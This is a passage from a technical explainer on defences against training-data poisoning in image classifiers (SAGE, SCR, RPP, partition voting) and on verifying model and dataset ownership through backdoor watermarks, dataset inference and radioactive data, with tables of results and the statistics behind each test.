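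The clean examples also have to cover every class. In a separate comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 200 images when the clean examples were balanced across classes, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were chosen at random. The researchers didn't test what happens if one of the supposedly clean examples is poisoned. They also warn that a poisoner could make the poisoned images less alike, and that features learned from everyday photographs may not suit medical scans.

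### Subtracting what clean images explain

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, look for triggers without needing examples of poisoned images. Their method uses 30 trusted images per class, or 300 for CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. It tries to reproduce each suspect image's features by blending those of clean images from the same class, then examines the part that the blend fails to reproduce.

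1. Train a network on the suspect set and use it to compute features h for every image.
2. For each suspect image, choose the blend of clean features that comes closest to h. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, and a small penalty discourages the blend from relying on just a few images.
3. Subtract the blend from h. The remainder, r, is called the residual.
4. In each class, model the residuals as two groups, one centred on zero and the other on an unknown point u. If many images share a trigger, their residuals should shift in the same direction, towards u.
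5. Compare the length of u across classes. Continue only with classes where it exceeds the median by more than ten times the typical deviation from the median.
6. In those classes, score each image by how far its residual extends in the direction of u. Flag it if the score is above a threshold calculated from the trusted images.

In the earlier dog example, a close-up of a face and a picture of a whole body would get different blends. The ordinary difference between them would largely disappear from the residuals, making the trigger easier to see.

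Yang, Huang and colleagues tested twelve trigger attacks, eight with changed labels and four with clean labels. They included only versions that succeeded more than 80% of the time without a defence. The poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 were 1% to 5%, or 500 to 2,500 images.

| Dataset | Attacks tested | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 99.7% | 2.0% |
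| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The test closest to the 25-image example used 50 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 (0.1%). SCR found all 50 and wrongly flagged 0.11% of the clean images, or about 55, so about half of the flagged images were poisoned, much better than 4%.

SCR also did better than confusion training, which detected 80%, 62% and 87% on the three datasets. But confusion training had only 300 clean images for CIFAR-10 in this comparison, compared with 2,000 in its designers' tests. This may help explain why it found none of the poison from the adaptive blending attack in this comparison, but 96% in its designers' tests.

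Although the overall false-alarm rates are low, the target class probably loses a large share of its clean images. Step 5 normally leaves only that class for closer inspection, so nearly all the false alarms should fall there. On CIFAR-10, 2% of all clean images is roughly a fifth of one class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which have 500 training images per class, the average rates imply a loss of 40% to 50% of the class. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 2 to 4 percentage points lower than when the researchers removed exactly the poisoned images, although overall accuracy hardly differed.

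Without step 5, the false-alarm rate rises to between 47% and 63%. The direction u is fitted to the suspect images, so many of them score higher along it than the trusted images do, even in a clean class. Step 5 assumes the poisoner has only one target class. If every class had a similar shift, none would stand out, and the researchers leave attacks with several targets to future work.

SAGE and SCR thus suit different attacks. SAGE works well against attacks on single photographs, for which SCR has no published results. SCR has much stronger results against triggers, including clean-label ones, although the two papers tested different versions of these attacks. A developer who doesn't know which kind of attack to expect could run both, but would get false alarms from both.

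### A certificate for poisoned images

Neither SAGE nor SCR comes with a guarantee. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a detector with two guarantees, one about finding poison and one about false alarms. It relies on the observation that a network's prediction on a triggered image tends to change less under random noise than its prediction on a clean one.

1. Train a preliminary network on the suspect set.
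2. Add random noise to each image three times. Each time, record the largest change in the probability of any class, and average the three values to get the image's score.
3. Compute the same score for 100 trusted images and use the sixth-lowest as the threshold.
4. Flag every suspect image with a score at or below the threshold.

The first guarantee concerns the size of the trigger, ‖δ‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. Lin and colleagues state that the detector will certainly catch a poisoned image if

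‖δ‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(b)),

where

- σ is the strength of the noise;
- p is the probability that the network gives to the target class when the trigger is present;
- ζ is an upper limit on the poisoned image's score, for which they substitute the detection threshold;
- b is an upper limit on the chance that the network chooses the target class for a noisy image without the trigger;
- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

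With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the trigger would have to be at least 2.1 in size. The theorem assumes that noise always lowers the target class's probability on triggered images, which held for at least 99.6% of images in the paper's tests. The method also assumes one trigger and one target class, a preliminary network that has learned the backdoor, and trusted images that the poisoner can't alter.

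However, the published proof doesn't support the claim. It shows that noise must change the probabilities on a triggered image by at least a certain amount, which is a lower limit on the score. Detection requires a low score, so the proof would need an upper limit. The argument implies that any poisoned image the detector catches must have a trigger at least as large as the bound, but not that the detector catches every trigger of that size. The evidence that RPP can find poison therefore comes from experiments.

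The second guarantee is sounder. If a clean suspect image comes from the same distribution as the n trusted images, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. The chance of a false alarm is then at most

α + 1/(n + 1),

where α is the error rate that the developer chooses. With α = 5% and n = 100, this is about 6%. When Lin and colleagues drew the trusted and test images from the same pool of clean pictures, the false-alarm rate stayed within this limit in at least 95% of runs.

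In the main tests, though, false-alarm rates reached about 30% on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. One likely reason is that the trusted images didn't match the suspect ones. When the trusted images had the same class proportions as the training set, false-alarm rates on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3% to 12% in tests of the BadNets attack. Another possible reason is that the preliminary network was trained on data that included the suspect images, which may make its predictions on them unusually stable.

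### When some classes are rare

The work on RPP focuses mainly on datasets with classes of unequal size. Its unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 keeps one class large and shrinks the other nine. At a ratio of 100, the large class has 5,000 images and each of the others has 50. The poisoner adds a trigger to images from the small classes and labels them as the large one. The network already tends to choose the large class, which makes the attack easier. On handwritten digits, 18 poisoned images (0.3%) were enough for a success rate above 95%.

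Averaging Lin and colleagues' results over ten trigger attacks on CIFAR-10 gives these figures:

| Largest class compared with smallest | RPP detection | RPP false alarms | Confusion training detection | Activation clustering detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 95% | 9% | 83% | 66% |
| 100 times as large | 71% | 13% | 4% | 15% |
| 200 times as large | 59% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

Detectors that compare clusters or classes almost stop working when the classes are very unequal in size, because the small classes have too few images to show what is normal. RPP holds up better because it scores each image separately, but it misses two-fifths of the poison at the highest imbalance ratio. A network trained on imbalanced data gives stable answers on many clean images as well as poisoned ones. On pictures of house numbers, RPP's threshold fell from about 0.5 with equal classes to about 0.001 at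 a ratio of 200. A poisoner who knew about RPP could also use a weaker trigger and compensate by poisoning 10% of the training set. RPP then caught 99.7% of the poison with equal classes but only 46.5% at a ratio of 200.

Deleting every flagged image is riskier here than in the opening example. At a ratio of 100, the training set has 5,450 images. A detector could flag all 50 images of one small class and still have an overall false-alarm rate below 1%. If those images were deleted, the network would never learn that class, and overall accuracy might not show the failure if the test set is as unequal as the training set.

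RPP's 6% limit doesn't prevent this, since it applies to an average over all clean images. If the 100 trusted images have the same class proportions as the training set, only about eight come from the nine small classes combined, so the large class almost entirely determines the threshold. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative trusted images could cause uneven false alarms, especially for underrepresented groups.

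A developer should therefore count false alarms separately for each class. It may also be worth paying an expert to examine the flagged images in small classes before deleting any, since these images are few and hard to replace.

### Outvoting the poison

A developer can also keep all the training images and limit how much any one of them can change the classification. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one network on each, and classifies a new image by a vote of the networks.

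A fixed rule assigns each training image to a part using only the image itself, for example the sum of its pixel values. Adding an image therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. The training must also be repeatable, so the program sorts the images and fixes the random seeds. The poisoner can't change the answer with fewer than a certain number of insertions or deletions, whatever the images look like. For a leading class with a votes and a runner-up with b, the guaranteed number is

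⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the leader and 1 if it goes to the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 networks, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote 40 to 10. In the worst case, 15 inserted images land in 15 different parts and switch 15 votes, making the vote 25 to 25. If ties favour the original leader, the answer stays the same, so the guarantee covers 15 insertions. If ties favour the runner-up, it covers 14. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may end up in a different part. The guarantee therefore covers only seven altered images under either tie rule.

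The guarantee applies to one test image at a time. It means only that the poison can't change the classifier's answer for that image, and the answer may still be wrong. It holds for clean-label attacks, and also for triggers if the developer counts the votes on the triggered image.

Accuracy falls because each network trains on a small fraction of the data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

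| Dataset | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

An ordinary network reaches more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the developer gives up at least 20 percentage points for protection against nine changes. That wouldn't protect against the 25 images in the opening example. Even a unanimous vote of 50 networks would protect against only 25 insertions, or 12 altered images. Using more networks would raise this maximum, but each would learn from fewer images and the votes would become less decisive.

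The guarantees are also weaker for small classes. If a class has 25 images spread at random over 50 parts, about 60% of the networks train on none of them and can't vote for that class. Lin and colleagues found that 50 networks correctly classified 56% of CIFAR-10 test images with a guarantee against nine changed labels when the classes were equal in size, but only 15% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

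If the poisoner can change only labels, voting reduces accuracy much less. Each network can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use only the labels in its own part of the training set. With 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy and a guarantee against 392 changed labels.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) further improved the guarantee for changed labels. Levine and Feizi assume that one wrong label is enough to switch a network's vote. The newer method calculates how many wrong labels each network can withstand, then finds the fewest that could switch enough votes to change the result. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changed labels withstood was up to 26.5% higher for ten networks with this calculation than for 1,000 networks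 without it. The calculation is exact for idealised, infinitely wide networks, but the guarantees for ordinary ones are looser.

Progress against inserted or altered images has been slower. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extended the voting method and strengthened its guarantees. Mohgaonkar and colleagues still describe voting over separate parts as the state of the art for general poisoning.

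Voting schemes may have little room for improvement. Under the lethal dose conjecture of Wang and colleagues, if a task takes about n images to learn, no defence trained on N images can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. Dividing the training images into parts of about n gives N/n votes, so the guarantee from voting is already on that scale. If the conjecture is right, large improvements would have to come from networks that learn from fewer images.

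## How do planted examples show that a model was copied?

A model's owner can also use planted images as a watermark. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) developed a version of this method in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, and researchers were still adapting it in October 2026.

### Planting the watermark

1. Choose the trigger set. Adi and colleagues used 100 abstract pictures that belong to none of the classes.
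2. Give each picture a class at random. One of the abstract pictures became an "automobile".
3. Train the classifier on the ordinary images and the trigger set together.
4. Publish a cryptographic commitment to every picture and label. Nobody can read the contents from it, and the owner can't change them afterwards.
5. When a suspect model turns up, open the commitments in front of a judge. The judge checks that the pictures and labels are the ones committed to, runs the suspect model on the pictures, and counts how often it gives the owner's label.

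On CIFAR-10, the 100 pictures add only 0.2% to the training set. But Adi and colleagues added two of them to every batch of 100 ordinary images, so the network trained on each picture about ten times as often as on each ordinary image. Unlike the images in a typical backdoor attack, the pictures share no pattern, so the network needs this repetition to memorise the answer for each one separately.

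As in Liu and colleagues' procedure, the owner must commit to the planted examples before the dispute. The judge must also check that their labels are wrong, since any good classifier would match correct labels.

Opening the commitments reveals the trigger set, and a thief who sees it can retrain the model to give different answers. The procedure therefore needs a judge who will keep the trigger set secret. An owner could plant several trigger sets and reveal one in each dispute, but planting too many reduces the model's accuracy.

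Adi and colleagues also sketch a way to prove ownership in public with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof can show that the model gives the committed labels, but a person has to look at the pictures to confirm that those labels are wrong. The owner therefore commits to extra pictures, and the verifier opens a random half of them for inspection. A single correctly labelled picture has an even chance of staying unopened, but if there were many, the verifier would almost certainly open at least one. The researchers left a practically efficient version of the proof as an open problem.

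### What the watermark has to do

A useful watermark must leave clean accuracy alone. This one did, in networks trained from scratch with the trigger set:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no watermark | Clean accuracy, watermark | Matches out of 100, no watermark | Matches out of 100, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 93.8% | 7 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 1 | 100 |
| ImageNet | 66.6% | 66.5% | 0 | 100 |

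The watermark must also be hard to remove. Someone who knows the method but not the planted pictures shouldn't be able to erase it with much less work than training a new model. Adi and colleagues prove that their scheme has this property, but the proof assumes that the underlying backdoor is hard to remove. Only experiments can test that assumption, and later researchers found ways to remove such watermarks.

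Finally, the watermark must not support false claims. An accuser shouldn't be able to prepare a trigger set in advance that matches a model they have never seen, and someone who has seen only the owner's published commitments shouldn't be able to claim the watermark as their own.

### How many matches are enough?

A thief may alter the stolen model, so the owner can't expect all 100 matches to survive. The judge needs to know how many an independent model could get by luck. For n trigger images, c classes and m matches, the usual formula is

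p = Σ C(n, k) × (1/c)^k × (1 − 1/c)^(n−k), for k = m to n.

This is the calculation from the ten-image example in the first section. It gives the chance of at least m matches if each trigger image has an independent one-in-c chance of a match. With 100 trigger images and ten classes, luck alone should produce about ten matches.

| Matches out of 100 | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|
| 12 | 30% |
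| 16 | 4% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 30 | about 2 in 100 million |

So 12 matches out of 100 are no evidence of copying, while 30 are overwhelming evidence, even though the suspect model doesn't match the owner's other 70 labels. With more classes, even fewer matches are needed. Adi and colleagues retrained a watermarked ImageNet model on CIFAR-10 and still found 24 matches. With 1,000 classes, chance alone would produce about 0.1. But they had kept the original output layer, and a thief offering a ten-class service would probably have discarded it.

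### Independent models don't guess at random

Real networks strongly favor some classes when they are given strange pictures, but the formula seems to assume that an independent model picks a class at random. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed 10 million random inputs to a network trained on CIFAR-10. It put 99.6% of them in a single class and none in five of the ten classes. A network trained on CIFAR-100 put 94% in one class and none in 49 of the 100.

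The formula still holds if the owner's labels are random. Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, point out that when the owner draws each label uniformly and without reference to the suspect model, the chance of a match is exactly 1/c, however biased the model is. For example, a model that answers "frog" to everything matches only the labels that happen to be "frog", and the number of those labels follows the formula.

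The formula was checked with 36,000 tests per dataset, in which the trigger set was unrelated to the model. With 50 trigger images and ten classes, the formula gives a 0.94% chance of at least 11 matches. The observed rates were 0.93% on handwritten digits and 0.97% on pictures of clothing.

Many schemes don't use random labels, however, so how often a model matches them depends on how it already tends to classify the images. In *SoK: How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) measured how often real models without a watermark match different kinds of trigger set. For each scheme, they generated 100 trigger sets of 100 images and tested them on 30 CIFAR-10 models and 20 ImageNet models. They fitted a normal curve to the results and used it to find the watermark accuracy that an independent model should exceed only 5% of the time.

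| Trigger images | Owner's labels | Formula, CIFAR-10 | Measured, CIFAR-10 | Measured, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | Random | 15% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Pictures from an unrelated domain | One class | 15% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary images with a fixed mark | One class | 15% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary images with fixed noise | One class | 15% | 49% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial examples | True class | 58% | 53% | 72% |

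(The formula column uses a normal approximation. In the last three rows, the measured values are the highest among several settings of the scheme.)

The formula works for the scheme of Adi and colleagues but fails badly for the noise scheme, in which the owner adds the same noise to every image and gives them all the same label. If an independent model puts such noisy images in that class, it matches many of them at once. The formula gives the chance of 49 matches as about 5 in 10²³, but the measured chance is about one in 20.

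The last row comes from *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, in which Le Merrer, Perez and Trédan (2017) put the chance of a match at one half rather than one in c, because they chose trigger images so close to a decision boundary that only two classes are plausible. Under that assumption, 30 matches out of 100 would be fewer than the 50 expected by chance. One half was a reasonable guess for CIFAR-10 but too low for ImageNet, where the owner would need 72 matches rather than 58.

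Some recent work still relies on the simple assumption that an independent model will match the target label with probability 1/c, where c is the number of classes. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses this assumption to calculate the chance of a false claim, with a threshold of 20%, or 400 matches out of 2,000. But it describes trigger images that combine pictures from four classes and share one target label. If an independent model had a 25% chance of putting such an image in the target class, it would pass the threshold practically every time.

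Measuring which classes the model tends to predict can also give misleading results. Choi and colleagues used their measurements to calculate that the chance of 14 matches out of 100 is about 2 in a trillion, which would make 14 enough to claim ownership. But they assumed exactly ten expected matches, which is right only if about ten of the labels name the class the model predicts most often. Their labels come from the owner's digital signature and won't divide so evenly. About one random set of labels in eight has at least 14 in any given class, and a model that nearly always predicts that class would then get about 14 matches without being a copy. The ordinary formula puts the chance of 14 matches at 12%, which is a much safer estimate.

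An owner should therefore draw the labels at random and be able to prove it. With any other labels, the judge has to compare the suspect model with real independent models, and 20 or 30 of those can only support a threshold of around 5%. The judge can't conclude from them that a result would happen only once in a million times, unless the judge trusts the fitted curve far beyond the data.

### Proof without planting anything

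A thief who imitates a model through its online service normally sends it ordinary images. The copy never sees the abstract pictures, so it is unlikely to learn the owner's labels for them. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) instead tests for knowledge of the owner's training data, which every successful copy should inherit. This knowledge is a fingerprint rather than a watermark, and an owner can use it on a model already in service.

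The method relies on the fact that training tends to push decision boundaries away from the training images. It therefore takes a slightly larger change to the image to alter a classifier's answer on an image it was trained on than on a new one.

Maini and colleagues show why with a simple linear classifier. Each input has one part that determines its class and D other numbers that are pure noise with variance σ². Training adds every example, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, to the classifier's weights, so the weights contain a copy of each example's noise. When the classifier sees a training example again, the noise lines up with its own copy. This increases the margin, a measure of the distance from the boundary, by an average of

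Dσ².

The noise in a new example has no copy in the weights, so its expected contribution is zero.

This difference is hard to detect in a single image because noise from the other training examples also affects the margin. This noise grows with the training set, but a larger set also gives the owner more images to average over, and in this simple model the two effects cancel out. Testing one image can therefore be little better than guessing, even though testing the whole set is almost always right.

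Real networks have curved boundaries, so the owner has to measure the distances. Maini and colleagues describe two ways:

- With the model's files, the owner searches for the smallest change to the image that produces each of the other classes. They measure its size in three ways, which gives 30 numbers per image for a ten-class model.
- With only black-box access, the owner picks a random direction and alters the image step by step until the label changes. They record the distance and repeat this for 30 random directions. The researchers call this method Blind Walk.

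Blind Walk often worked better than searching for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction, even though it uses less information. Maini and colleagues suggest that the search finds small pockets of misclassification, which exist even around training images, while random directions measure the average distance to the decision boundary.

The test then runs as follows:

1. Measure the distances on the owner's own model, for private training images and for public images that it has never seen.
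2. Train a small network to tell the two groups apart by their distances. It learns to give private images low scores.
3. Measure the distances on the suspect model, for equal numbers of private and public images, and score them with the same small network.
4. Use a t-test to check whether the private images have a lower average score. If the difference is significant, the owner claims the model. If not, the result is "inconclusive", which doesn't clear the suspect.

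The table shows the p-values for Blind Walk with just ten private images.

| Suspect model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 10⁻⁴² | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Copy with further training | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Different architecture, owner's data | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Distilled from the original, owner's data | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Imitation from the original's probabilities | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
| Imitation from the original's labels | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 |
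| Independent model | 0.68 | 1 |

The order makes sense, since models further removed from the training data give weaker evidence. I wouldn't read the exponents literally, though.

Each p-value combines 100 repeated tests through a harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the smallest values. On CIFAR-100, ten images weren't enough to expose an imitation. For the imitation made from probabilities, the owner needed about 40 images to get the p-value down to 1%, or 20 with access to the model's files.

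Testing 100 images with dataset inference takes up to 30,000 queries, compared with 100 for a set of 100 trigger images. Dataset inference also requires the owner to reveal some private training data.

Dataset inference shows that a model learned from the victim's training data, which can be true even if the model isn't a copy. In a test on ImageNet, Maini and colleagues treated one public model as the victim and correctly found that two others, AlexNet and Inception V3, had trained on the same data, though neither was a copy of the first. The method therefore makes sense only if the training data is private. Even then, it can wrongly flag independent models trained on separate but similar data, as *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) reports.

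### Reading more than the label

Owners could also make the watermark itself harder to lose by using trigger images that resemble ordinary ones. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, argue that this runs into a limit when the judge sees only labels. Their bound is

I(Ŷ; W | Y) ≤ log c − I(Ŷ; Y),

where Ŷ is the model's label for a trigger image, Y is the image's true class, W is the owner's secret label, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A label from ten classes can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the model uses all of that to report the true class, nothing is left for the watermark.

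The bound applies to the trigger images and doesn't by itself imply any loss on other images, since a model could in principle give 100 secret wrong answers and be right about everything else. But a network may not be able to learn the wrong answers without also making errors on other images. Hu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 250 rotated images from one class. When all of them had the same wrong label, clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 82.5%. The drop is slightly larger than the class's share of the test set, which is a tenth, so the network had probably relabelled most of the class. With random labels, clean accuracy fell only to 91.6%, but watermark accuracy dropped from 92% to 16% after further training on clean data.

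Their alternative, TOPMark, uses the probabilities of the top k classes, which many services return along with the label.

1. Use altered training images as the trigger set and assign each one a secret bit, 0 or 1.
2. Use a secret key to divide the classes into two groups.
3. For each trigger image, set aside the model's main answer and average the remaining probabilities within each group. The group with the higher average gives the bit.
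4. Train the model to produce the right bits while still classifying ordinary images correctly.

Say a model gives a rotated frog 94% for "frog", 3% for "dog", 1% for "truck" and 1.5% for "cat". If the key puts dogs and trucks in group 0 and cats in group 1, group 0 has the higher average, 2% against 1.5%, so the bit is 0. The model still labels the image "frog", and the watermark is in probabilities that most users ignore.

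TOPMark reduced accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points on six datasets of images, text and tables. On the three image datasets, Hu and colleagues tried to remove the watermark by retraining, pruning and distillation, and still detected it in 99.5% of cases on average. The scheme of Adi and colleagues averaged 64.5% in the same comparison. These results use the full list of probabilities, but further tests on CIFAR-100 and a text dataset gave similar results with only the top three.

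The detection rates were measured at a false-positive rate of 5%, which Hu and colleagues estimated from 20 clean models. One false alarm in 20 is fine for comparing methods but far too many for an accusation. If the secret bits are random, the binomial formula applies again, with a one-half chance of matching each bit. The owner would then need 77 matches out of 100 to get about the same p-value as 30 matches with ten classes. The test also depends on the suspect's cooperation, because a thief can run a service that returns only labels.

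### A classifier that learns differently

Poursiami and colleagues tried Adi and colleagues' method on hyperdimensional classifiers, which are designed for small devices. These classifiers turn each input into a list of 10,000 numbers and compare it with a prototype list for each class. They choose the class whose prototype points in the direction most similar to the input's. The simplest version builds each prototype by adding up the lists for all the training examples of that class in a single pass. Two others, AdaptHD and OnlineHD, go through the data repeatedly and adjust the prototypes only when they misclassify an example.

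The researchers used 50 trigger inputs with random labels, repeated until they made up 1% of the training set. Across four datasets (two of images, one of speech and one of motion-sensor readings), the two versions that learn from mistakes averaged 48 to 50 matches and lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. The single-pass version gave 3 to 8 matches, about as many as expected by chance. The few trigger inputs have little effect on it among thousands of ordinary examples, whereas a classifier that learns from mistakes keeps adjusting until it labels them correctly. The single-pass version reached a p-value of 0.001 on handwritten digits when the share of trigger inputs was raised to 15%, but on pictures of clothing it didn't reach that threshold even at 50%.

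The same verification formula therefore applies, but the method of planting examples depends on how the classifier learns. The test is still weak against imitation. In every run, it failed to identify substitutes trained only on a watermarked model's answers to ordinary inputs, including the conventional neural networks tested for comparison. On handwritten digits, the substitute network agreed with the original on 98.5% of its answers but matched only 5 of the 50 trigger labels, the number expected by chance.

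## How can a dataset's owner tell that a model was trained on it?

Suppose a hospital publishes labelled scans for research only, and a company uses them to train a commercial classifier from scratch. The hospital can truthfully claim that the company used its dataset, even if the hospital has never trained a model of its own. This differs from a claim of model theft, which would be false here because the company hasn't copied anyone's model.

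A positive test for a dataset watermark shows that the dataset shaped the model, but not who used the dataset or whether they had permission. Models trained by licensed users react to the watermark too, so the owner also needs records of who held a licence. A model stolen from a licensed user may also react, even though the thief never had the data.

Dataset owners have less control than model owners, who can decide how often the network sees each planted example. A dataset owner can only alter images and labels before release, without knowing what network others will train or how. Dataset inference, described in the previous section, needs no alterations, but it only makes sense for private data. The methods below are for data that the owner wants to share.

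### A backdoor as the mark

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*, mark a dataset in the same way that BadNets poisons one.

1. Choose a trigger, a target class and a share of the images to mark. The main tests marked 10%, or 5,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.
2. Add the trigger to those images, change their labels to the target class and release the dataset.
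3. When a suspect model turns up, take 100 ordinary test images from other classes. For each one, record the probability that the model gives to the target class without the trigger and with it.
4. Use a one-sided paired t-test to check whether the trigger raises that probability by more than a margin τ, which the researchers set at 0.2.

The test is paired because it compares each image with its own marked version. If the average rise over m images is D and the rises have standard deviation s, the statistic is

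t = (D − τ) / (s / √m).

For example, with 100 images, an average rise of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.30, t is 3.3 and the p-value is about 0.0006. With the same number of images and standard deviation, an average rise of 0.22 would give a t of 0.67 and a p-value of about 0.25, which is no evidence that the model was trained on the dataset.

The measured rises were much larger. Li and colleagues tried a line and a cross as triggers, either pasted on or blended in faintly, on CIFAR-10 and on 200 classes of ImageNet. Models trained on the marked data showed average rises of 0.72 to 0.99, with p-values of 10⁻²³ or less. Models trained on unmarked data showed almost no rise and had p-values of 1. The same was true of models trained on marked data but tested with the wrong trigger. Marking the data lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on the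 ImageNet classes.

The backdoor doesn't have to work every time. The researchers proved that the owner can reject the innocent explanation if

√(m − 1) × (W − β − τ) > t* × √(W − W²),

where W is the share of triggered images that the model puts in the target class, β is an upper limit on the target class's probability without the trigger, and t* is the critical value of the t-distribution. With 100 images, β = 0.05, τ = 0.2 and the usual 5% threshold, W only has to be about a third.

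If the service returns only labels, the owner can't measure a rise in probability, so Li and colleagues use a rank-based method, the Wilcoxon test. It still identified every model trained on marked data, but with p-values of up to 0.018. They also advise choosing a target class near the middle of the numbered list, because the test may fail if the class's number is very high or very low. It is strange for evidence to depend on the numbering of classes, which is arbitrary. Counting matches and applying the binomial formula from the previous section would avoid this problem.

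### An innocent model can react to a trigger

A tiny p-value from the t-test doesn't establish that a model was trained on the dataset. The test's null hypothesis is that the trigger raises the target class's probability by no more than τ, whereas the judge wants to know whether the model is independent of the dataset. In *Data Taggants*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) object that nobody has proved that independent models stay below this margin, and that the choice of margin has no theoretical or empirical support.

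The t-test could wrongly flag an independent model. With the fixed-noise scheme in the previous section, a few independent models could be expected to put about half of the marked images in the owner's chosen class. In such a model, the noise would probably raise that class's probability by well over 0.2, so the t-test would flag it. Testing more images would make the mistake worse, because the p-value shrinks towards zero whenever the true rise exceeds the margin. The judge needs to know how much independent models vary, but the test measures only variation between images within one model.

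An owner can reduce this risk by measuring the trigger's effect on several independent models before release. Alternatively, the owner can design the mark so that their random choices determine the null hypothesis, regardless of how an independent model behaves.

### Shifting features in a secret direction

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that marks a dataset by changing the images' pixels in ways a person can't see. It leaves every label unchanged. The name comes from the radioactive tracers that doctors follow through the body.

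The owner starts with a trained feature extractor f and draws a random direction u in its feature space for each class. To mark an image x, the program searches for a nearby image x′ that minimises

−(f(x′) − f(x)) · u + λ₁‖x′ − x‖ + λ₂‖f(x′) − f(x)‖.

The first term pushes the features in the direction u. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, keep the pixels and the features close to the original. The program also crops and resizes the image at random during the search, since whoever trains on it will probably do the same.

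The mark gets into the model through the classification layer, which has a list of weights w for each class. Training pulls w towards the features of that class's images. If the features of many of those images are shifted slightly in the direction u, w shifts somewhat in that direction too.

To test a suspect model, the owner measures the cosine of the angle between u and w. If the model was not trained on the marked images, u is a random direction independent of w, and the cosine has a known distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, where d is the number of features. With 512 features, the standard deviation is 0.044, so a cosine of 0.1 would have a p-value of about 0.01. This holds for any independent model, however it treats unusual images, provided that the owner drew u at random and fixed it in advance.

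The signal in one class may be weak, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes with independent directions. Fisher's method combines their p-values by adding up −2 ln(p) over the classes and comparing the total with a chi-squared distribution. For example, ten classes with a p-value of 0.1 each would give a combined p-value of 0.0008.

A network trained from scratch computes its own features, in which u has no meaning. The owner therefore runs ordinary images through both networks and fits a linear map between their features. The test then compares u with the weights translated by this map.

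Sablayrolles and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet with 1% of the images marked, about 12,800 of 1.28 million. The p-value was about 10⁻⁴, and accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the unmarked network's, which is the usual variation between runs. Random cropping during training made the marks easier to detect. With central crops only, the p-value at the same marking rate was about 0.2. The researchers suggest that many crops of one image act as varied training data but all point in the same secret direction.

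The owner prepared the mark with ResNet-18, but it also worked on networks with other designs. With 1% of the training images marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and 0.007 for VGG-16. Two public networks trained without marked images had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected by chance.

However, these tests need the suspect model's files. An owner who can only query the model (black-box access) can check whether its loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones, but this worked only when about 20% of the training set was marked. Alternatively, the owner can train a substitute model on the suspect's output probabilities and examine the substitute's weights. This gave a p-value just under 10⁻³ with 2% of the training set marked, but it takes a very large number of queries, and the service has to return the full list of probabilities.

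The researchers present the method as a proof of concept for users who train as usual, without privacy noise, adversarial training or any attempt to remove the mark. They acknowledge that analyzing the feature space would probably reveal the secret directions.

### Random images as secret keys

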